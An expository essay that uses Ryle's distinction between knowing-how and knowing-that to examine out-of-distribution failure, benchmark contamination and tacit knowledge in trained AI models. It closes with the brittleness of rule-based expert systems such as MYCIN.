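# Know-how, factual knowledge and out-of-distribution failure in learned AI systems

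## What separates a skill from a fixed routine

Know-how is the ability to do something well in varied circumstances. People show it when they play chess, argue a case or set a broken bone. Factual knowledge, or knowing-that, is knowledge of a truth that a sentence can state, for instance that Sussex is an English county or that bishops move diagonally. The two often go together, but a person can have either without the other. Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher at Oxford, made the distinction famous in 1949, and Hubert Dreyfus later used a related idea to criticize computer programs built from explicit rules.

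The distinction now matters for AI systems that learn from examples. A trained model may do a task well because it has something like a skill, which adjusts to circumstances, or because it applies fixed patterns that happened to work on the examples it learned from. Nobody can tell which from the answers alone when the cases are familiar, but the fixed patterns can fail badly on unfamiliar ones.

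### Knowing the rules and playing the game

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, imagines a boy who can recite the rules of chess accurately but can do nothing more. Nobody would say that he knows how to play. Another boy has never heard or read the rules. He learned by watching other people's games and noticing which of his own moves they accepted and which they rejected. He now makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks a rule, so he knows how to play even though he cannot state the rules. Ryle judges whether each boy knows how to play by what he does on the board. He adds that a foreign scholar may similarly master the theory of English grammar and still speak the language less well than an English child.

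Ryle argued against intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, so that a good player must first consult a rule and then carry it out. He thought this starts an endless regress, because people can also choose and apply rules well or badly, and doing that well would require consulting another rule. He also thought that know-how grows by degrees, while factual knowledge does not. A champion knows the game better than an ordinary player who knows it pretty well, but nobody partly knows that Sussex is a county.

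Know-how requires more than reliable performance. A good clock keeps time and a circus seal performs its tricks without a slip, but Ryle calls neither intelligent. Two boys may give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other by working it out. For Ryle, each habitual performance is "a replica of its predecessors", whereas a person exercising an intelligent capacity is still learning, so earlier performances modify later ones. Drill produces habits, as when a recruit repeats the motions of sloping arms until he can do them in his sleep. Training includes plenty of drill, but it also develops the pupil's judgement through criticism and example, which is how the recruit learns to shoot or read a map.

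### Four tests from a mountaineer and a marksman

Ryle's mountaineer crosses ice-covered rocks in the dark in a high wind. Unlike someone walking on a pavement, he is ready for emergencies, economises his effort and makes small experiments. He tends not to repeat mistakes, and if a new trick works he keeps it and improves on it. Ryle's marksman has just hit the bull's eye, but onlookers cannot tell from one shot whether he was skilled or lucky. If he has the skill, he can hit the bull or come close again when the wind strengthens, the range alters and the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, his next few will probably get gradually closer to the centre. He can also advise the man beside him on how much to allow for the wind.

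These cases yield four tests of whether a performance comes from a capacity or from a routine. The first is *success when conditions change*, which the marksman shows in a rising wind. The second is *correction and improvement after error*, which he shows in his later shots. The third is *readiness for cases that the routine does not fit*. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen the runaway donkey, but he is prepared for it, and his readiness already shows in how he handles the controls on an empty road. The last is *varied exercises of one capacity*. Someone who knows how to tie a clove-hitch can tie it, correct a bad one, teach a beginner, and work out which mistake produced a faulty knot. Ryle does not require that the person be able to describe how to tie it, since a well-trained sailor boy may tie complex knots and spot bad ones without being able to do so. Failure to explain is therefore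 weak evidence against know-how, much weaker than failure to recognise a bad knot.

None of the four decides the question alone. Ryle describes a drunkard at the chessboard who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck because most of his other moves break the rules, he probably wouldn't repeat it in the same position, and he couldn't explain it. They are judging what he would do in situations that have not arisen. Such judgments about people usually take guesswork, but an experimenter can often test a computer model directly by putting a thousand variants of one question to identical copies of it.

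### A multiplication table and a procedure

*Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017), a study of Ryle's view of skill, quotes a passage in which he later returned to arithmetic. A child who can only go through the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. The child must also be able to answer questions out of order and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. On this account, to learn is to become ready for "variable calls within certain ranges", and the width of the range is crucial.

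A printed table of the 144 products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and the procedure for long multiplication both give the right answer to every question in that range, so no test within it can distinguish them, however long. A question such as 13 × 17 can, because the table has no entry for it, while the procedure adds 13 × 7 = 91 to 13 × 10 = 130 to get 221. The procedure also relies on memorised products, but it needs only the 81 products of the digits from 1 to 9, fewer than the table contains. It works for every pair of whole numbers because it combines those products using rules for zero, carrying, shifting and adding.

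A reader can see where a printed multiplication table ends, but the limits of many trained models are harder to see because the models return some answer to almost any input. Suppose a table ended at 12 × 12 and returned its nearest entry whenever it lacked the right one. For 13 × 17 it would give 144, which is 77 too low but in the same form as its correct answers.

Long multiplication does not pass all four tests either, if a machine or an inattentive pupil merely follows the steps.

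| Test | Table of 144 products | Long multiplication, followed mechanically | A person who can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when conditions change | Fails beyond 12 × 12 | Works for any two whole numbers | Works, with more slips as the numbers grow |
| Correction after error | A misprint stays | A slip in carrying goes unnoticed | Sees that 13 × 17 must exceed 130 and tries again |
| Readiness for cases the routine does not fit | No entry for the question about toes | No digits to line up | Sees that the question calls for 6 × 10 |
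| Varied exercises of one capacity | Products only | Products only | Also estimates, divides and marks other people's sums |

A system may therefore generalise without limit in one respect and still be rigid in the others, so a good score on larger numbers would not by itself show know-how in Ryle's full sense.

### How a model learns

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A language model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Nobody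 writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The same survey illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line of the riddle and chose the coffee bean.

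A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the model can still improve during a conversation by drawing on examples or feedback in the input. This is called in-context learning, and someone who types in three solved problems before posing a fourth is relying on it. It complicates the test of correction after error. The marksman can use on Tuesday what he learned on Monday, but a model starts each conversation without what it learned in the last one, unless someone has stored the material or trained the model again.

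The examples a model learned from have a certain range, and some kinds occur far more often than others. This range and frequency of cases is the training distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now meets, and inputs that differ in kind or frequency from the training distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the price of such a shift as a separate term. If P is the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and R a model's average error, then

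R(Q) = R(P) + Δ

where Δ is the added error from changing distributions. A test made of fresh questions from P estimates R(P) and leaves Δ unmeasured. For the multiplication table R(P) is zero, and beyond 12 × 12 the error is all Δ.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to answers stays the same, as when questions move from 12 × 12 to 13 × 17. In concept shift, the rule changes. For example, the product of 7 and 7 is written 61 in base-eight arithmetic. A system that still answers 49 is applying a template, which is a fixed way of classifying or answering a class of inputs, whether or not it suits the case.

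Templates can arise from shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the task is about. A pupil who always meets the seven times table in order can get every answer right by adding seven to the last one, without multiplying. In Zhao's simple model, one feature determines the correct answer everywhere, and another agrees with the correct answer at a rate that varies from place to place. If that rate is 95 per cent in training and 10 per cent in use, a system that relies only on the second feature falls from 95 per cent correct to 10 per cent, although neither the task nor the system has changed. If the rate was the same throughout the training data, those data would have contained no sign that it could change.

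A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives right answers in a limited range of cases. "To multiply by eleven, write the number twice" works from 1 to 9 but fails from 10 onward, since eleven times ten is 110, not 1010. Unlike a shortcut, a heuristic concerns the task itself, but only part of it. A world model covers much more. It is an internal representation of the states of an environment and how they change, and it can be used for more than one task. A chess program that tracks every piece's position could use that record to choose a move, reject an illegal one or predict a reply. A stored list of answers to common openings would only help it choose a move, and only while the opponent played moves on the list.

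Whether a model acquires a skill or a fixed routine depends partly on its inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. A learner who has seen only that 2 and 2 give 4 might conclude that the operation is addition, multiplication or raising to a power. All three fit the example, so the conclusion depends on the learner's inductive bias.

### Why novelty is hard to establish

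To apply these tests to a model, an experimenter needs to know which cases are new to it. This is easy for a multiplication table but may be impossible for a large language model, partly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers disclose little about their training data and do so inconsistently.

A wrong answer does not show that a question was out-of-distribution, and guessing whether it was is unreliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may mislead some models because it may be unlikely in the training data. Yet this is an old riddle, and a large collection of web text very probably contains it many times. The paper is more cautious about models that miscount the letters in a word. Unfamiliar input could be a factor, but reasoning models count the letters correctly, which suggests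 that the weaker models are simply poor at the task.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in the training data, can remain a problem even when those data are public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for it in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted as a near copy any item that poses the same problem in other words or supplies the idea needed to solve it. Their search covered all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1 per cent sample of the pre-training data. They found such copies for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the questions in a test drawn from the programming contest site CodeForces. Both figures are lower bounds. Developers' filters for removing test questions mostly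 compare strings of characters, and no single filter caught more than 6.5 per cent of the copies.

A question can be worded differently from anything in the training data and still pose a problem the model has already seen, and such reworded copies affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half, but it did not rise on a related test of detective puzzles. This suggests that the model had learned the style of one test and little about reasoning in general, though the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles from the start.

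The same difficulty arises with image models. Researchers used to train a model on a closed list of categories and then show it something from outside the list. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both pictures and text, rejects this method for models trained on open-ended data, because no such list exists and nobody can verify that a category is absent from their training data.

Researchers can be more certain that an input is new to a model if they train a small model on text they know well. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on simple stories written by another AI system, which the researchers expected to contain no spelling mistakes. They fed in the text letter by letter and then put a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Because the model should have had essentially no exposure to typos, they could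 control how far the test text shifted from the training data. However, a small model trained on children's stories may not behave as a large one does.

### Degrees of skill, and human failures

Many systems fall between the table of 144 products and the person who can multiply, so skill and template are best treated as the ends of a range. Ryle's remark that know-how comes in degrees supports this, but his interpreters disagree about how widely the remark applies. Bäckström and Gustafsson read him as treating skill and habit as different categories. On their reading, a habit never becomes a skill by growing more complicated, and the term "skill" applies only where it makes sense to ask how someone learned it and who taught them. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, thinks the contrast fails because Ryle confuses two senses of "automatic", failing to take care and no longer needing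 to. A man who automatically sets the burglar alarm whenever he leaves the office is more reliable because he does it automatically, and most of what people do is partly automatic.

For testing machines, it is more useful to treat the difference between a routine and a skill as a matter of degree. A system can cope with a small change but not a large one, or recover from some errors but not others, and an experimenter can measure both without deciding whether skill and routine differ in kind. If Bäckström and Gustafsson are right, though, no score on such tests would be enough to show that a machine has skill in the sense that a person does.

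People also carry routines into cases that do not fit them. Hertzberg borrows an example from the psychologist William James, in which a man goes to his room to dress for dinner but absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. In another familiar example, a man drops his briefcase into the rubbish bin and carries on with the rubbish bag in his hand. Genuine skill has limits too, and Ryle acknowledged in a later essay that practised abilities run without hesitation only in "normally propitious circumstances". Some mistakes depend on competence, since only a person who has partly mastered Russian can take a Russian phrase in the wrong sense.

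Such anecdotes don't provide a rate of human error to compare with a machine's, but they do show that a single failure in strange conditions is poor evidence that a person or model lacks know-how. Better evidence is whether the person or model notices that something has gone wrong and does better on the next attempt.

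## Philosophical arguments: is skill a kind of factual knowledge?

A good chess player seems to know facts that a poor player does not, for instance that this is the moment to give up a pawn. Perhaps know-how is just factual knowledge of this sort, a view called intellectualism. If so, a model that stored enough of the right facts would have the skill. Ryle rejected intellectualism, and most philosophers agreed with him for about fifty years. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived it in 2001, and philosophers have debated it since.

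### The regress argument

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) describes a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly. An intellectualist may object that the opponent does not attend to the right maxim at the right moment. But a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and even if he does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying the first would itself have to be applied, which begins a regress. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

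Philosophers have since tried to state the argument exactly. *Knowledge How*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the intellectualist Carlotta Pavese, sets out one version with three premises. A proposition is what a that-clause states, and contemplating a proposition means bringing it to mind.

- *Action premise:* whoever does something uses know-how for doing it.
- *Intellectualism:* this know-how consists in knowing some proposition.
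- *Contemplation premise:* to use knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate it.

Suppose a woman ties a knot. By the action premise, she uses know-how. If intellectualism is true, she is using her knowledge of some proposition *p*, and to do that she must contemplate *p*. But contemplating *p* is also an action, so it requires know-how, which consists in knowing a further proposition *q* that she must also contemplate. She would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions before she could tie the knot. People do tie knots, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects intellectualism.

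Carl Ginet rejected the contemplation premise instead. He argued that someone leaving a room can turn the knob and push the door automatically, acting on his knowledge that this will open it without formulating that proposition aloud or in his head. Stanley and Williamson, following Ginet, also restricted the action premise to intentional actions, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how but a clumsy man who tumbles by accident does not. With that restriction, the regress stops as soon as someone contemplates a proposition without intending to, as a driver may when she brakes at a red light. Alva Noë suggested that such contemplation might be intentional but unconscious, though it is hard to see why it always would be.

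These replies defeat the contemplation version, as even critics of intellectualism concede. *Know-How and Propositional Knowledge* describes the usual form of the objection as an attack on a straw man. In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë declines to defend Ryle's argument but thinks a similar regress argument succeeds.

One version of Ryle's regress argument replaces the premise about contemplating propositions with an *employment premise*, which says that anyone who uses knowledge of a proposition also uses know-how for using it. Suppose a woman uses her knowledge that *p* to tie a knot. She then needs know-how for using *p*. If that know-how consists in knowing *q*, she also needs know-how for using *q*, and so on, even if she never recites these propositions to herself. Intellectualists reply that knowledge may simply take effect, more like a reflex than an action. They add that if using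 factual knowledge always required further know-how, using know-how presumably would too, and Ryle would face the same regress.

A chess player can know the right maxim and still fail to apply it. In 2017, Brian Weatherson revived the regress argument against intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. His version starts from intelligent performances, whether or not they are intended, such as a driver remembering to check the blind spot when reversing or a chess player thinking of the right maxim. If every such performance manifests know-how, and know-how is factual knowledge, then applying that knowledge intelligently requires further factual knowledge, and so on. Intellectualists reply that checking the blind spot may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age but are not guided by it.

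That answer stops the regress, but if no know-how guides the choice between maxims, the intellectualist still has to explain why one of two players who know the same maxims chooses better. So the regress argument does not refute intellectualism, but it does show that something has to select and apply factual knowledge, and that this cannot always be more factual knowledge. Ryle makes the point with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise and still does not see that the conclusion follows. No further sentence will help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. A computer does not have this difficulty, because its circuits execute instructions without first looking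 up an instruction for doing so.

### The swimming lesson

The insufficiency argument, which does not depend on any regress, is that someone can know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and tells a novice, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The instructor is right, and the novice believes her. The novice now knows that this way of swimming is a way for her to swim, which is roughly what Stanley and Williamson take knowing how to swim to be. But she might still be unable to swim, and drown if someone threw her into the pool.

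Stanley and Williamson reply that she knows the right proposition but does not think of it in the right way, or under the right "mode of presentation". Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* gives the example of John, who may believe that a certain man has burning trousers without realising that he is that man. John will drop and roll only if he thinks of the man as himself. On this reply, knowing how to swim requires thinking of a way of swimming under a *practical* mode of presentation, which brings with it complex dispositions to act.

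John Koethe objected that Stanley and Williamson's reply is circular. They accept that a person who knows how to do something can do it unless something impedes her. Suppose a woman thinks practically of a way of swimming but does not know how to carry it out. She might then be unable to swim even though nothing impedes her, and by their own principle she would not know how to swim. To avoid this result, they must say that thinking practically of a way of swimming already includes knowing how to carry it out, so their analysis of know-how presupposes know-how.

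Glick thinks that an intellectualist could escape by giving up the principle about impediments, but that it would then be even less clear what practical thinking contributes. His main objection is that practical thinking may depend on know-how that the person already has. A pianist in the middle of an intricate run can think of it as "these movements" in a way that no listener can. Perhaps she can do so only because she already knows how to play the run, whereas intellectualists need her know-how to consist partly in the thought. The comparison with John also fails. John needs only to think of the burning man as himself, but a man who cannot wiggle his ears would hardly learn to do so by thinking about wiggling a little differently.

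Stanley later tried to defend the view that know-how is factual knowledge without appealing to practical modes of presentation. He suggested that a novice knows only that she could swim after training, but needs to know that she could swim in her present physical state. Glick countered with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims while her body stays the same. Mary watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if she got into the pool.

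Pavese answers the charge of obscurity with a model from computing. *Featured Philosop-her* (Pavese, 2016) and, at more length, *Practical Senses* use operational semantics, which gives the meaning of a program by the steps a machine takes in running it. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can execute and specifies how to combine them. To represent a task practically is to represent it through instructions that one can execute, down to the smallest operations. A person who represents swimming this way can swim, but the novice at the poolside does not represent it this way. *A Theory of Practical Meaning* (Pavese, 2017) extends the idea to the commands by which the brain controls movement.

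Pavese's account is much clearer than talk of a special way of thinking, and it at least partly answers the charge of circularity, because the smallest operations are simply things the system can do. A follower of Ryle can reply that these bare abilities then explain the skill. The account also implies that anyone who knows how to do something is able to do it, which many intellectualists deny. And it does not distinguish a skill from a template. "Find the row, find the column, read the number" is a program just as long multiplication is, and anyone who can read a printed table can execute every step of it. Both methods represent multiplication practically, even though the table only goes up to 12 × 12.

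### One kind of knowledge, two, or neither

Some philosophers think the debate rests on a mistake. Julia Tanney argues in *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that Ryle used his two phrases in a technical sense, not as names for two mental states. He used "knowing-that" to mean considering recipes, maxims and other instructions to guide one's actions, and "knowing-how" to mean acting intelligently without considering them. Tanney gives the example of her puppy, Rasteau, who has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when she tells him to, or that he knows that he should. The two sentences mean the same thing in this setting, and nobody would credit the dog with two kinds of knowledge or with grasping a proposition.

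Tanney also thinks that positing inner states with propositional content brings the regress back, because one can always ask what makes a state engage its content properly. Saying that the right state is triggered "appropriately", though not intelligently, doesn't explain the success. Her warning counts against anyone who infers the structure of the mind from the grammar of "knows how". It has less force against someone who wants to find out what in the dog's brain makes him sit, although Tanney doubts that an account of this mechanism would still be an account of thinking.

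In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington reverse intellectualism by treating factual knowledge as a kind of know-how. On their view, to know that a dog is in the room is to know how to represent that fact, ground the representation in the fact itself, use it to guide action and store traces of it, and also to have exercised this know-how. The exercise is necessary because a man who can recognise his dog does not know that it is in the room when it is somewhere else. They also show why grammar cannot decide between their view and intellectualism. An intellectualist can restate "she knows how to swim" as "she knows that this is a way to swim". Piccinini and Hetherington can restate that as "she knows how to represent accurately that this is a way to swim", which the intellectualist can restate in turn, and so on without end. They therefore look to how the brain works for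 an answer.

Ryle ends his lecture by arguing that discovering a fact and retaining it both depend on know-how. Suppose a man can recite a list of road distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley. When someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle calls this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". Longworth (2025) asks what factual knowledge would enable a person to do if it were a capacity. Ryle's example suggests one answer, that it would enable the person to solve other problems. Researchers can test a language model for this capacity without deciding which kind of knowledge is basic, by checking whether the model also uses a fact it states correctly when a different problem requires it.

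### Whether skill presupposes concepts

A second dispute concerns what happens in the mind during skilful action. John McDowell holds that in mature human beings "embodied coping is permeated with mindedness", so that even unreflective action involves concepts. Dreyfus, better known for his criticism of rule-based AI, replied in *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007) that skills in which a person is fully absorbed have a content that is neither conceptual nor linguistic. He allows that people benefit from monitoring themselves while they learn, receive coaching or solve a problem. But he thinks a performer who monitors herself while performing falls back to "at best competence". *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority* explains that Dreyfus disputes how large a part the mind, as McDowell conceives it, plays in dealing with the world, and does not reject the conception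 itself.

Dreyfus (2007), again replying to McDowell, borrows an example from Martin Heidegger. A carpenter who notices that a hammer is too heavy for the job is applying a concept. When the work is going well, he simply hammers, without dealing with the hammer's weight or its being too heavy.

The carpenter's experience does not fully support Dreyfus's conclusion. If attention spoils an expert's stroke, then expert hammering does not involve deliberate monitoring, but a concept might still shape what the carpenter does without his attending to it, just as Ginet's man acts on his knowledge of the door. Speech is a harder case for Dreyfus because an orator chooses words for what they mean, yet Dreyfus counts masterful oration as absorbed coping, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a book of essays on the debate. The weakness of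 McDowell's position is that if concepts can be at work unnoticed in any skilled act, it is unclear what would count as an act without them.

Joseph Rouse, a contributor to that book, separates the question of whether concepts are present and operative in a performance from the question of whether it makes sense to judge the performance by rational standards. Both men's positions can conflate the two. An observer may rightly call a chess program's move a sound defence of the bishop even if nothing in the program represents defence. In that case the concept is the observer's, and there is a considerable risk of mistakenly crediting it to the system because, as Piccinini and Hetherington point out, the vocabulary of knowledge is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour.

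In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but it fits equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared animal with slitted pupils would distinguish between these two rules, but other rules would still fit its behaviour.

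To show that the network itself uses a concept of ear shape, researchers would need to find an internal state that varies with ear shape, alter it without changing the picture, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They would need to alter the state because the network's answers may not depend on it, even if it varies with ear shape. The case would be stronger if the network also used the same state for other tasks, such as describing the ears. A philosopher who thinks that having a concept involves giving reasons would still require more evidence.

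### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding uses this kind of evidence to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge, in the sense the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. A system knows a rule explicitly if it stores and retrieves a statement of the rule, as some rule-based programs do. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match it. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system stores no statement of the rule, but the rule describes an internal structure that guides what the system does. Davies sets three criteria for tacit knowledge, which Budding explains with an imaginary network that names the cities where landmarks stand.

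*Semantic description* requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. Budding thinks language models plainly meet this requirement, because they take in and produce words.

The main criterion is *causal systematicity*, which requires that when inputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal cause accounts for the matching answers. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same component, and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate should lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each sentence separately might give identical answers, but researchers could tell the two networks apart by intervening on them. Changing a common cause alters every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised link alters only one answer. This test is also Budding's reply to W. V. Quine, who asked how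 anyone could tell which rule actually guides a speaker when many others fit the speaker's behaviour.

Budding cites as evidence an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a stored association in the language model GPT-J so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly spared unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng's method may not reliably find where a fact is stored.

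*Syntactic structure* requires inputs with the same meaning to share a physical property that makes the system process them alike. Davies thought that neural networks don't meet this requirement, because the word "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". Budding thinks a weaker requirement is enough, namely that similar inputs have similar representations, so that the model can treat them alike. Language models have an embedding layer that turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists.

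The weakened criterion gives Budding's argument little support by itself. "Eiffel Tower" and "Tokyo Tower" are similar phrases that call for different answers, so closeness alone cannot determine how a model processes an input. Besides, the embedding layer of a typical language model gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. Context makes a difference only in later layers, so any grouping of whole sentences by meaning must happen there. Budding's argument therefore rests on the editing experiments.

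If those results hold up, they count against the idea that a model has only memorised separate sentences, but not against the idea that it uses templates. A model might answer "49" to every wording of "seven times seven" through a single internal process, which would satisfy Davies, and still wrongly answer "49" when someone asks for the product in base eight. A common cause shows that the model uses some general rule, but not how widely that rule gives correct answers.

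Ryle dismissed talk of "implicit" knowledge as a shuffle, because a player might have any number of maxims implicitly and still play like a fool. Davies's notion avoids this complaint, since a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the corresponding structure actually produces its performance. But this requirement may make tacit knowledge something close to know-how. Budding leaves open whether it counts as knowledge. One reason for doubt is that tacit states tend to serve a single purpose, such as forming sentences, whereas a person can use a belief for many. One of her examples is better evidence of this wider use than the paraphrases are. After a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it generated a statement that a walk to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. This is a small case of Ryle's workshop-possession, like working out the distance to Nettlebed.

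### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul say that a language model has *instrumental knowledge* if it answers a suitably wide range of prompts well enough, with replies that are often relevant and roughly true. They think the model gets this knowledge by inferring from a text what task it faces. For instance, "TL;DR" signals that a summary comes next. *Worldly knowledge* is more demanding. A person has it of a proposition when she uses a world model to grasp what the proposition is about. For example, someone who knows that a ball balances on a box more easily than a box on a ball draws on a mental model of how objects move and respond to forces.

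They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 about this ten times and got the right answer every time. When they posed the same physical problem with a sphere and a cube, GPT-4 wrongly answered eight times out of ten that a cube on a sphere is easier to balance. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were based on which words tend to occur together, and that this works less well for rarer phrases. In Davies's terms, GPT-4 was not causally systematic about this fact. However, this was one puzzle given to one model in 2023, so it is only slight evidence about language models in general and isn't evidence about later ones.

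Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model could get worldly knowledge from text alone through compression. A network too small to memorise its training text has to compress it, and one way to do so is to recover the processes that produced the text, including the physical events that people were writing about. They cite a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. They also give reasons not to generalise from it. The model had more than a million training examples from a tiny domain, and every square had its own symbol. The match was much weaker with ordinary language. In one study, the relations among colours inside language models correlated at only about 0.2 with human colour perception, even though colour has a simple structure and people write about it often.

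Their own hypothesis is that a language model will acquire only as much worldly knowledge as improves its performance on frequent tasks, because world models take a lot of computation. A rough model is enough to predict whether spilt liquid will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a finer one, so they expect more errors on that task. The hypothesis is testable only if researchers measure the computation the world model takes and the demands of the task separately from the result. Otherwise they could explain any success by saying that the world model was worth the computation, and any failure by saying that it was not.

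The definition of instrumental knowledge requires a "wide" range of prompts, but Yildirim and Paul do not say how wide. A printed multiplication table would meet it for small numbers. The definition of worldly knowledge may be too strict for some of what people know. A student who learned from a teacher that Ithaca is in New York State knows it, whether or not she pictures a map. A world model matters more for facts such as the one about the ball and the box, because a person who understands why that fact is true can reason about cubes, eggs and barrels too.

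### Where argument gives out

Philosophers often settle such questions by asking what people would naturally say about a case, but in this debate the answers conflict. *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality* (Farkas, 2018) discusses Pat, an imaginary ski instructor who has successfully taught complex stunts for years but has never been able to do them. John Bengson and Marc Moffett find it obvious that Pat knows how to do them, and 81 per cent of respondents agreed in a survey they ran with Jennifer Wright. Ellen Fridland finds it just as obvious that a gymnastics coach in the same position does not know how, and she thinks the survey question missed some nuances. Opinions also divide over Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from made-up instructions that happen to be correct.

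Farkas concludes that the ordinary notion of know-how is unstable and proposes a narrower one: the ability to succeed reliably at something, developed and refined through reflection. Under that definition, whether a language model has know-how depends on whether anything in its training counts as reflection. Under Ryle's, it depends on how the model performs in new conditions. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has know-how.

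Argument can show that some inferences fail, such as the one from reciting a rule to being able to apply it. But finding out whether GPT-4 went wrong about the cube because it relied on familiar phrases requires experiments. Researchers have to change the words, the shapes and the model's internal states one at a time and see which changes alter the answer.

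## What rule-based AI and its critics established

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers tried to write down experts' knowledge as facts and rules that a computer could apply. Their programs were in effect a practical test of something close to intellectualism. Some did very well on the cases their builders had in mind and failed oddly on others. Hubert Dreyfus argued that more rules would not fix these failures. He later raised a different objection to neural networks, which learn without being given rules.

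### A program for treating infections

An expert system is a program meant to reproduce an expert's knowledge and ability in one field. One of the best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by the program's builders, describes a knowledge base that stored MYCIN's medical knowledge, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a separate inference engine that chose which rules to apply and when. The original version had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*.

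MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal. To establish C, it looked for a rule that ended in C, such as "if B, then C", and then for a rule that ended in B, such as "if A, then B". If no rule ended in A, it asked the doctor whether A was true, and a yes established B and therefore C. Since every step was a rule, the program could show the doctor how it had reached its advice. The if-then form is ancient, and MYCIN's builders mention Babylonian tablets of about 650 BC that contain medical rules in this form.

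In his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), a founder of AI research, reports that the program scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists who had to work in the same way. But for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of untreated diarrhoea first.

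McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned and usually don't recognise their own limits. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. It collected information about each patient but never compared patients, so making it learn from experience would have been hard. If a doctor entered the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers identified only after the program was finished, it returned "unrecognized response". In Ryle's terms, it was not ready for cases that the routine did not fit.

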